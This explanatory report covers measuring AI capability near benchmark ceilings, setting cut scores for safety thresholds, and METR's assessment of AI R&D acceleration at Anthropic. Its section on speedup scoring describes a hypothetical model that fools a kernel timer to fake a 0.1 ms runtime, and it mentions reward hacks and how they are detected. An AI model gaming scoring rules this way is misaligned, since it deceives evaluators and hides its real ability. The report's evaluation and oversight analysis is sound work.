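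Lewis adds that benchmark authors choose questions with current models in mind. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The new reasoning models of 2024 were especially good at these subjects, so part of that year's acceleration might come from a change in the tests. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI also found the acceleration in other measures, including time horizons, but Lewis suspects that those share the problem. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

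Lewis's objection to time horizons would also apply to a perfect Rasch scale, because it would measure only how likely a model is to answer benchmark questions correctly. Lewis uses running speed as a comparison. It is on a ratio scale and helps footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

Lewis is right that the scores alone can't establish that progress became 1.9 times faster rather than 1.5 or 2.5 times. But some comparisons of gains hold however the scale is stretched. If one developer's models go from 130 to 150 while another's go from 135 to 145, the first developer made the larger gain, because its range contains the other's. For gains at different points on the scale, an evaluator can convert the index back into expected scores. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%. A reader can judge how much that improvement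 matters without assuming that the next 10 points matter equally.

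## Scores near the floor or the ceiling

On ARC-AGI, moving from 150 to 160 on the capability scale would raise a model's expected score from 72% to 96%, and moving from 160 to 170 would raise it only to 99%. An evaluator with only ARC-AGI results could easily tell a model at 140 from one at 150, but could hardly tell one at 170 from one at 180. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of information when test-takers score at or near the highest possible score. A floor effect is the same loss at the bottom of the range, where every model fails almost everything.

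### Four kinds of ceiling

| Limit | Example | Can a better model go past it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical maximum | 100% of questions correct | No |
| Physical or statistical limit | A kernel's shortest possible runtime, or the irreducible loss | No |
| Upper anchor, when the evaluator clips scores there | An expert's result, scored as 1 | Yes, but its score stays at 1 |
| Hardest task in the suite | A 30-hour task, for a time horizon | Yes, but no task shows how far |

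Two kernels that run at the hardware limit tie because they are equally fast, so a better timing method couldn't separate them. But when an evaluator clips scores at the expert's level, two models that beat the expert get the same score even though one may be much better.

The practical maximum can be lower than the logical one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise.

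Top models can also have indistinguishable scores without being near a ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls this stagnation, and reserves "saturation" for cases where the scores are also close to the highest observed. More runs or questions may fix stagnation, but fixing saturation requires harder questions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a saturation index, e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the top scores divided by its standard error. A gap of two standard errors gives 0.02 and a gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, which counts as high. A small, noisy test could reach 0.78 with every model scoring 30%, so the evaluator has to check the scores as well as the index.

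### Why the same gain gets harder

Going from 50% to 60% accuracy removes a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten elevenths. The questions a model still gets wrong at that stage are usually ones that earlier models also failed.

Kernels have the same problem near the hardware limit. If the limit is 4 ms, nobody can make Model A's 5 ms kernel more than 1.25 times faster. If a language model's irreducible loss is 3.0 nats, a drop of 0.1 nats removes a tenth of the avoidable loss starting from 4.0, and half of it starting from 3.2.

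### How precision falls near 0 and 1

Item response theory puts a number on the information lost. Let p be the chance that a model passes a question with slope α. A small rise in ability changes p at a rate of αp(1 − p), and the result of one attempt has a variance of p(1 − p). The information that the question gives about ability is the square of that rate divided by the variance:

I = [αp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = α²p(1 − p)

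With n such questions, the standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√(nI). The table gives the results for 100 questions, each with a slope of 0.21 on the ECI scale.

| Chance of passing each question | p(1 − p) | Standard error, in ECI points | Questions needed for the precision of 100 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.2 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1.6 | 278 |
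| 99% | 0.0099 | 4.8 | 2,525 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 15.1 | 25,025 |

A question therefore gives about 25 times as much information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly as when it has a 99% chance. The figures are the same at the floor, with 1% in place of 99%. The last row is optimistic, because a model with a 99.9% chance on each question gets all 100 right nine times out of ten. A perfect score is consistent with any sufficiently high ability, so it gives a lower bound on ability but no best estimate.

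Steep benchmarks lose precision fastest as a model's capability moves away from the benchmark's difficulty. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI is steeper. If every question had its benchmark's slope, then for a model at 145.4, an ARC-AGI question would give about seven times as much information as a WeirdML question. For a model 30 points higher, the WeirdML question would give six times as much as the ARC-AGI question.

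### At the end of METR's task suite

A time horizon has no maximum value, so a ceiling appears as a very wide confidence interval instead of a cluster of high scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half of it. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the interval depends largely on the task lengths at which a model succeeds about half the time.

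The suite had about 230 tasks, but only 19 software tasks were longer than eight hours and none was longer than 30. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least sometimes and four of them reliably. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

In March, METR (2026) examined how much the result also depended on the analysis:

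| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8 hours long | Falls by roughly 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | Falls by roughly 25–40% |

In the first result, better performance oddly lowers the score. This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. A few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Tasks of 50 or 100 hours would have constrained the curve at long task lengths, but METR didn't have any.

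The public tasks matter because Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on several RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR suspects that the change reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. The noise correction addresses a different bias. The lengths of the longest tasks in a suite are likely to be overestimated, because the largest of many noisy values tend to have large upward errors. All of these estimates lie within the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

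In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR said it could still use the suite to distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but not to make precise comparisons.

The next model, Claude Mythos 5, went further beyond the suite's range. In June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It still sometimes misread detailed instructions, but METR could not set an upper bound from these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

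### One enormous speedup

Speedup has the opposite fault, because it has no ceiling until the kernel reaches the hardware limit, and a cheating program can appear to go past even that. Suppose Model A finds that the timer stops when its kernel starts instead of when it finishes, and the recorded runtime falls from 5 ms to 0.1 ms. With the same anchors as before and unchanged results on the other two tasks, its scores become:

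| Kernel score | At 5 ms | At 0.1 ms | A's average at 0.1 ms | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 1.19 | 1.25 | 0.63 | **0.89** |
| Speedup | 4.75 | 249.75 | **83.5** | 0.89 |
| Log speedup | 1.86 | 4.29 | **1.65** | 0.89 |
| Any of these, clipped at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | **0.89** |

With unclipped speedups, the loss and accuracy results have practically no effect on A's average. Taking the logarithm reduces the problem, but the false runtime still moves A from just behind B to well ahead. A genuine speedup of 1,000 from very slow starting code would have the same effect, so the evaluator can't detect cheating from the size of the average.

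The hardware limit helps catch impossible scores. If no kernel can do the work in less than 4 ms, a recorded runtime of 0.1 ms means that the timer is wrong or the program skipped some of the work. An exploit that cut the recorded time from 20 ms to 10 ms would pass this check. METR examines the runs themselves for reward hacks, in which a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. Pass-fail scoring also limits each exploit to one false pass, although one false pass near the end of METR's suite could change the horizon by hours.

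### Harder tasks and the links between tests

The most direct way to fix a ceiling is to add harder tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did for METR's November update. But METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could leave their jobs for long enough to try.

This remedy assumes that longer tasks require more of the same ability. Cotra doubts this holds for very long tasks, because people can divide a month's project into pieces in a way they can't divide an hour's debugging. If one agent could reliably do 80-hour pieces and another could divide up the work, they might make progress on projects of any size, in which case length would no longer measure difficulty. Cotra thinks dividing up the work this way probably won't fully succeed, since dividing a six-month project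 cleanly might take two months.

New tasks also need a link to the old ones, and the information formula shows when a link is precise. Suppose two tests each have 100 questions with a slope of 1, and one model takes both. If it scores p₁ on the easier test and p₂ on the harder one, the estimated gap in difficulty and its standard error are

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

standard error = √(1/(100p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(100p₂(1 − p₂)))

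| Easier test | Harder test | Estimated gap | Standard error | Change if the model gets one more hard question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Testing more models that score 99% on one test and 1% on the other would average out chance errors, but not an error in the assumed shape of the curve's tails. All of those models would share that error, and the estimate comes entirely from the tails. Joining tests therefore extends a scale reliably only where some models score in the middle of both tests, or where intermediate tests connect them.

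Epoch AI built a mathematics index this way, from competition problems up to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It used results on individual questions, so the hardest questions in an easy test and the easiest in a hard one could provide some of the overlap. A question's slope can be too steep to estimate, for example when every model above a certain ability passes and every model below it fails. Epoch AI therefore penalised extreme slopes strongly enough to keep 95% of all slopes within a factor of ten of the median.

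### Clipping, counting nines and censoring

Clipping scores at the expert's result stops one kernel from dominating an average, but it also removes any differences above that level. This may be reasonable for a developer who only needs expert-level kernels, but an evaluator tracking progress past human level would need those differences.

Evaluators clip at the floor too. For WeirdML, Epoch AI rescales each question's score as

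(score − guessing rate) / (highest attainable score − guessing rate)

and replaces negative values with zero. With a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum of 90%, a score of 70% becomes 0.69, while scores of 10% and 25% both become 0. This assumes that differences below the guessing rate are meaningless. In fine-tuning they may not be, because an agent that only taught a base model the answer format would get no credit.

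Lupidi and colleagues' "march of 9s" scale spreads out high scores instead, and log-odds spread out both low and high scores. But these scales also spread out the noise. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 correct adds 0.04 to the log-odds, going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, and going from 99 to 100 adds an infinite amount.

Both scales also assume that a perfect score is possible. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, so GPT-4.1 made 13% fewer errors. If models can't get credit for the 6.5% of questions that are faulty, the avoidable errors fell from 4.8% to 3.3%, a 31% reduction. The loss has the same ambiguity because its floor is unknown.

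Another approach is to record a capped result as "at least this much", which statisticians call censoring. An ordinary result contributes the probability density at its value to the calculation, and a capped result contributes the probability of a result at or above the cap. Suppose a suite caps speedups at 8x, or three doublings, and 84% of a model's kernels reach the cap. If the true speedups, measured in doublings, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, their mean is four doublings, or 16x. If the standard deviation is 2, the mean is five doublings, or 32x.

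The kernels below the cap give some evidence about the spread, but estimates above the cap depend on the assumed distribution. If every kernel reaches the cap, the data give no upper bound. Human times need the same treatment, because when someone gives up after six hours, we know only that the task would have taken them longer. Counting such failures lengthened the horizons in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

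### Tighter and looser budgets

An evaluator can make an easy test harder by allowing fewer tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports how six models' accuracy fell as the limit tightened from 256,000 tokens to 1,000. Qwen3-Next scored 88.0% with 32,000 tokens and 60.2% with 8,000, and accuracy fell more steeply for models that wrote more. How much accuracy a model kept depended more on how few tokens it normally used than on its accuracy without a limit. Tighter limits therefore separate the models largely by how concisely they reason.

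Very low token limits cut answers off. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed fewer than 1% of answers. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found no real change in accuracy on two easy mathematics tests at any limit from 256 tokens upwards, so a limit in that range would not bring a model's score down from the ceiling.

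On harder tests, a tight budget can create a false ceiling. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit repeatedly:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
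| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the models also learned whether each submission was correct, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. A tight budget therefore understates the newer models' ability more than the older models' and can narrow the gaps between their scores.

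A flat curve of performance against budget doesn't show whether a model is near the floor or the ceiling. On a simulated 32-step cyberattack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both stopped improving as their budgets grew. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached a floor in its ability, whereas Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. They recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of at one.

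Restrictions can affect whether progress seems to accelerate. Of the four measures Epoch AI examined, only WeirdML showed no acceleration, and it allows just five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

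An evaluator can record how long each model takes to reach the same result instead of restricting the budget. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speedup factor of 1.8. This comparison would work even if both groups eventually reached the same minimum runtime, though the speedup factor could change with the target result. It also measures people working with a model, not the model alone.

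### Evidence in the solutions themselves

Two models may solve the same problem in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether those differences predict ability on harder problems. The researchers took a saturated set of questions, which the three best older models had all answered correctly, and gave an AI judge pairs of correct solutions to compare. They calibrated the judge's comparisons on the older models and used them to predict 16 newer models' abilities on questions outside the saturated set.

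The predictions' squared error was 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. The baseline is weak because it assumes every new model has the average ability of the older ones, so it misses even progress that all the new models share. In mathematics and science, the judge failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods, and judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. The method also depends on seeing a model's reasoning, which developers of closed models often don't release. Removing the reasoning from the solutions made the error three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science.

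## Using an index to decide whether a capability threshold is crossed

A company sometimes has to decide whether to apply stricter safeguards to a new model before better tests are available, and it may have only a noisy score from a test suite that is almost too easy for the model. A score isn't enough to make that decision. Somebody has to choose a cut score, the value at which the decision changes, and argue that models above it could cause the feared outcome. Somebody also has to judge how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one.

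Examiners who license nurses and pilots make decisions of this kind, and much of the theory comes from them.

### From a score to a danger

The psychometrician Michael Kane argues that a test is not valid or invalid in itself, because validity belongs to a particular use of its scores. Whoever uses the scores should write out each inference between the performance and the decision, then look for evidence where the chain is weakest. For an index of AI research ability, the chain might look like this:

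| Inference | Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The recorded 5 ms is the kernel's real runtime | The agent fooled the timer |
| Generalisation | The agent would do about as well on other tasks of these kinds | The suite is small, or the developer trained the model on similar tasks |
| Extrapolation | An agent with this index could do much of an AI company's research | Real research includes work that no task in the suite covers |
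| Decision | At this level, the company should tighten its safeguards | The danger begins at a lower level, or a higher one |

Repeated runs and more tasks help with the first two inferences but not much with extrapolation. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where success is slow to confirm. An index made of checkable tasks could therefore rise much faster than ability at other kinds of research work.

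### Where to put the cut

In 1971, William Angoff described the best-known way to set a cut score. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The panellist's cut score is the sum of these chances. If the chances on a three-question test are 90%, 60% and 30%, the cut score is 1.8 correct answers. The examiners then average the panellists' cut scores.

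The bookmark method, from the 1990s, uses item response theory. The panellists get a booklet with the questions in order of difficulty, and each marks the last one that the borderline candidate would probably get right. "Probably" usually means a chance of two in three. With the curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, a candidate has that chance on a question of difficulty D and slope α when

capability = D + ln 2 / α

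Suppose the bookmark falls on a question with a difficulty of 145.4. The cut then depends on what "probably" means and on how steep the question is:

| Required chance of success | Cut with a slope of 0.21 | Cut with a slope of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Two in three | 148.7 | 154.1 |
| 80% | 152.0 | 162.7 |

On the shallower question, changing the convention from 50% to 80% moves the cutoff by 17 points, compared with a gap of 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

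Both methods rely on a panel that knows what a borderline candidate is like. Senior nurses know this because they have trained many nurses who were only just competent. In AI research, the borderline candidate would be the least capable agent that could speed up the research dangerously, and a panel has no past examples of such an agent to learn from. Its members could guess at the agent's kernel runtimes and training losses, but they would also be guessing whether an agent with those results would be dangerous.

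Examiners sometimes reverse the procedure. They ask teachers which of their real students are borderline, then look at those students' scores. AI companies can similarly ask their researchers what a real model can do. They can also use a reference point from human performance, such as an anchored score of 1 or a result that takes an expert 40 hours. These reference points are easy to explain, but they still need an argument connecting them to the danger. For example, an agent that does 70% as well as an expert at a hundredth of the price might speed up research more than one that matches the expert at full price.

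### Strength on one task and weakness on another

With kernels scored by speedup, Model A's index is 1.80, so it passes a threshold of 1 even though it covers only 0.25 of the distance to the expert on loss and 0.40 on accuracy. An average is a compensatory rule, which means strength on one task can offset weakness on another. Here, one very fast kernel offsets the weak results on loss and accuracy.

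A conjunctive rule requires a minimum score on every task. If the minimum is 0.75, Model B meets the rule with scores of 1.00, 0.875 and 0.80, and Model A does not. B's average is only 0.89, so a company using the average would restrict A and release B, while a company using the conjunctive rule would do the opposite.

The conjunctive rule is attractive if research needs every skill, but noise in the scores can make a capable model fail it. Suppose such a model has a 90% chance of reaching the minimum on any one task, independently of the others. It would pass all three tasks 73% of the time, but it would pass all ten tasks in a suite of ten only 35% of the time. Adding tasks therefore makes the rule more likely to miss a dangerous model.

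People can also supply the skills that AI agents lack. Suppose agents could instantly finish the tasks that fill 80% of researchers' time. Researchers would still have to do the other 20%, but projects would go five times faster, even if the agents failed every test of that remaining work. A conjunctive rule therefore suits a threshold for replacing researchers completely, but is a poor guide to whether research is speeding up.

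### Errors on either side of the cut

Suppose a model's estimated index is 0.95, with a standard error of 0.1, and the cut is 1. The estimate is below the cut, but only by half a standard error. If every true value was equally plausible before the test (a flat prior), the chance that the true value exceeds 1 is about 31%.

The chance that the model has crossed the threshold depends a good deal on the prior. It is 31% with a flat prior, but would fall to 4% if earlier models suggested a value of 0.8, give or take 0.1, and rise to 64% if they suggested 1.1 with the same margin. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve the standard error and, with the flat prior, lower the chance from 31% to 16%.

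Whether 31% is too high depends on the cost of each error. If P is the chance that the model is over the threshold, tightening the safeguards is worthwhile when

P × cost of missing a dangerous model > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Tighten safeguards if P is above | Estimate at which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 0.87 |
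| 99 times as high | 1% | 0.77 |

A company that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on an estimate of 0.95, even though it is below the cut. It can do this openly by setting a second, lower value at which it acts.

All these figures assume that the only error is chance variation between runs. But Model A's index was 0.61 or 1.80 depending on whether the evaluator scored its kernel by runtime or by speedup, and a standard error of 0.1 does not account for that difference.

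### Pass marks in hours of human work

Anthropic avoided an average altogether in its system cards, the safety reports that it publishes with new models. It gave each research task its own pass mark and estimated how long a human expert would need to reach it. These are the marks for the five tasks on which the two Opus models split, with results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview:

| Task and measure | Pass mark | Human hours | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
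|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speedup | 300× | 40 | 190× | **399×** |
| Time series forecasting, mean squared error | Below 5.3 | 40 | 5.8 | **4.55** |
| Novel compiler, pass rate | 90% | 40 | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Language-model training, average speedup | 4× | 4–8 | **34×** | **52×** |
| Control of a four-legged robot, highest score | 12 | 4 | **20.96** | **30.87** |

Results in bold reach the mark. Opus 4.6 passes two tasks and Mythos Preview passes four, so neither would meet a rule that required passing all five. The marks are easier to compare in hours than in native scores, and the hours show that the suite is uneven. An expert needs half a day to pass the robot task but a week to pass the compiler task. On the kernel task, Anthropic equated a 200× speedup with 8 hours of work and a 300× speedup with 40, so going from 200× to 300× takes four times as long as reaching 200×.

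A pass mark of this kind is most useful for ruling out a capability. A model that can't do what an expert does in four hours is unlikely to replace the expert. Passing shows much less, since a researcher's job involves more than week-long tasks with clear scores. But whether a model fails also depends on the set-up. With a different scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached a kernel speedup of 427×, more than twice its result with the standard scaffold and well above the 40-hour mark.

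### Sixteen answers to one question

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work by February 2026. Anthropic's risk report that month therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic concluded that the model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

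This is the examiners' reversed procedure, with researchers judging a real model. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey results would have looked just as reassuring as if they had put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting respondents write in any percentage.

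Anthropic contacted the five employees who did not choose the lowest answer at first, and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result downwards, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. Employees also read in the survey's title and introduction that it would help to rule the danger in or out, and its central table covered abilities "we don't expect to see".

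METR's objection to the overall argument is more fundamental than its objection to the questionnaire. Anthropic treated AI systems' inability to fully automate research as sufficient for low risk, but progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. In the terms used above, Anthropic applied a conjunctive rule, which requires every skill, to a danger that could arise without all of them.

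METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the risk report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

### Anthropic's own capabilities index

Anthropic's current safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold for acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects that overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

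The threshold is now a rate of progress, so deciding whether it has been crossed requires measuring that rate. Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, often called AECI. According to the web summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, along with Epoch AI's public data. Few models connect the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI values are not directly comparable with published ECI values.

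To detect a change of pace, Anthropic plots the index against time, fits one straight line up to a chosen earlier model and another after it, and divides the slopes:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

If the index rose 15 points a year before the break and 29 points a year after it, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.9. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale's starting point or unit. Using it still requires equal steps to be equal gains all along the scale, and its value depends on where the analyst puts the break.

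A single jump can also look like acceleration. Suppose progress continues at 15 points a year, but one unusual model adds 10 points that later models keep. The index rises 25 points that year, which gives a ratio of about 1.7 even though the underlying rate hasn't changed. Results from more models after the jump would show whether the index keeps rising at the faster rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos, and that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

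### METR's assessment in November 2026

That estimate of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

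| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lewis argued that the shape of the curve behind such an index is a convention, and here the estimate can range from progress having hardly changed to having nearly tripled, depending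 on which convention is used.

Even taken at face value, the main analysis doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed. If 1.9 is the median and the upper half of the distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, the true ratio has about a 40% chance of exceeding 2.

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If so, there was a jump and a smaller but lasting acceleration.

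Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Besides the index, the team considered intermediate measures from model training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

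Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could at least list the kinds of evidence it was unable to describe.

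Readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, so its independence matters more than usual. Bot Mutiny notes that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

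### Whether the threshold was crossed

The second condition concerns the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

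Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which makes 1.72 when added to the baseline of 1. This would fall short of the threshold if the threshold applied only to AI's contribution. On Cotra's reading of the policy, total progress has to reach 2 and AI has to be a plausible cause, so the contribution from hiring doesn't have to be subtracted.

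The policy's baseline is also different from METR's. It is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its average was 15 points a year and its fastest sustained rate was 18, a rise of 29 points a year would give a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.9. But if AI was already helping during METR's baseline period, the proper baseline could be lower than 15 and the ratio higher than 1.9.

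Anthropic's own figures were close to the threshold months earlier. In its public report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said a true figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The errors in these estimates are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, even though the two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

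In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had stated in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

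They all place the rate near 2, so they disagree less than it seems. An early warning is meant to start preparations in time, and waiting for proof that the ratio exceeds 2 would defeat that purpose.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Another test of the claim is how much faster researchers work with AI. This differs from how much faster capabilities grow, and Cotra sets out how the two might be related. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better software. If each contributes one unit of growth a year, doubling the total to four units without speeding up compute growth requires software to contribute three units, triple its original rate. Cotra's range for this increase is 2 to 3 times.

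Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the speedup would take about 10 times the labour today.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier self-reported figure. It asked Anthropic to define such claims more precisely and suggested that a third party run the surveys. Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight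 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

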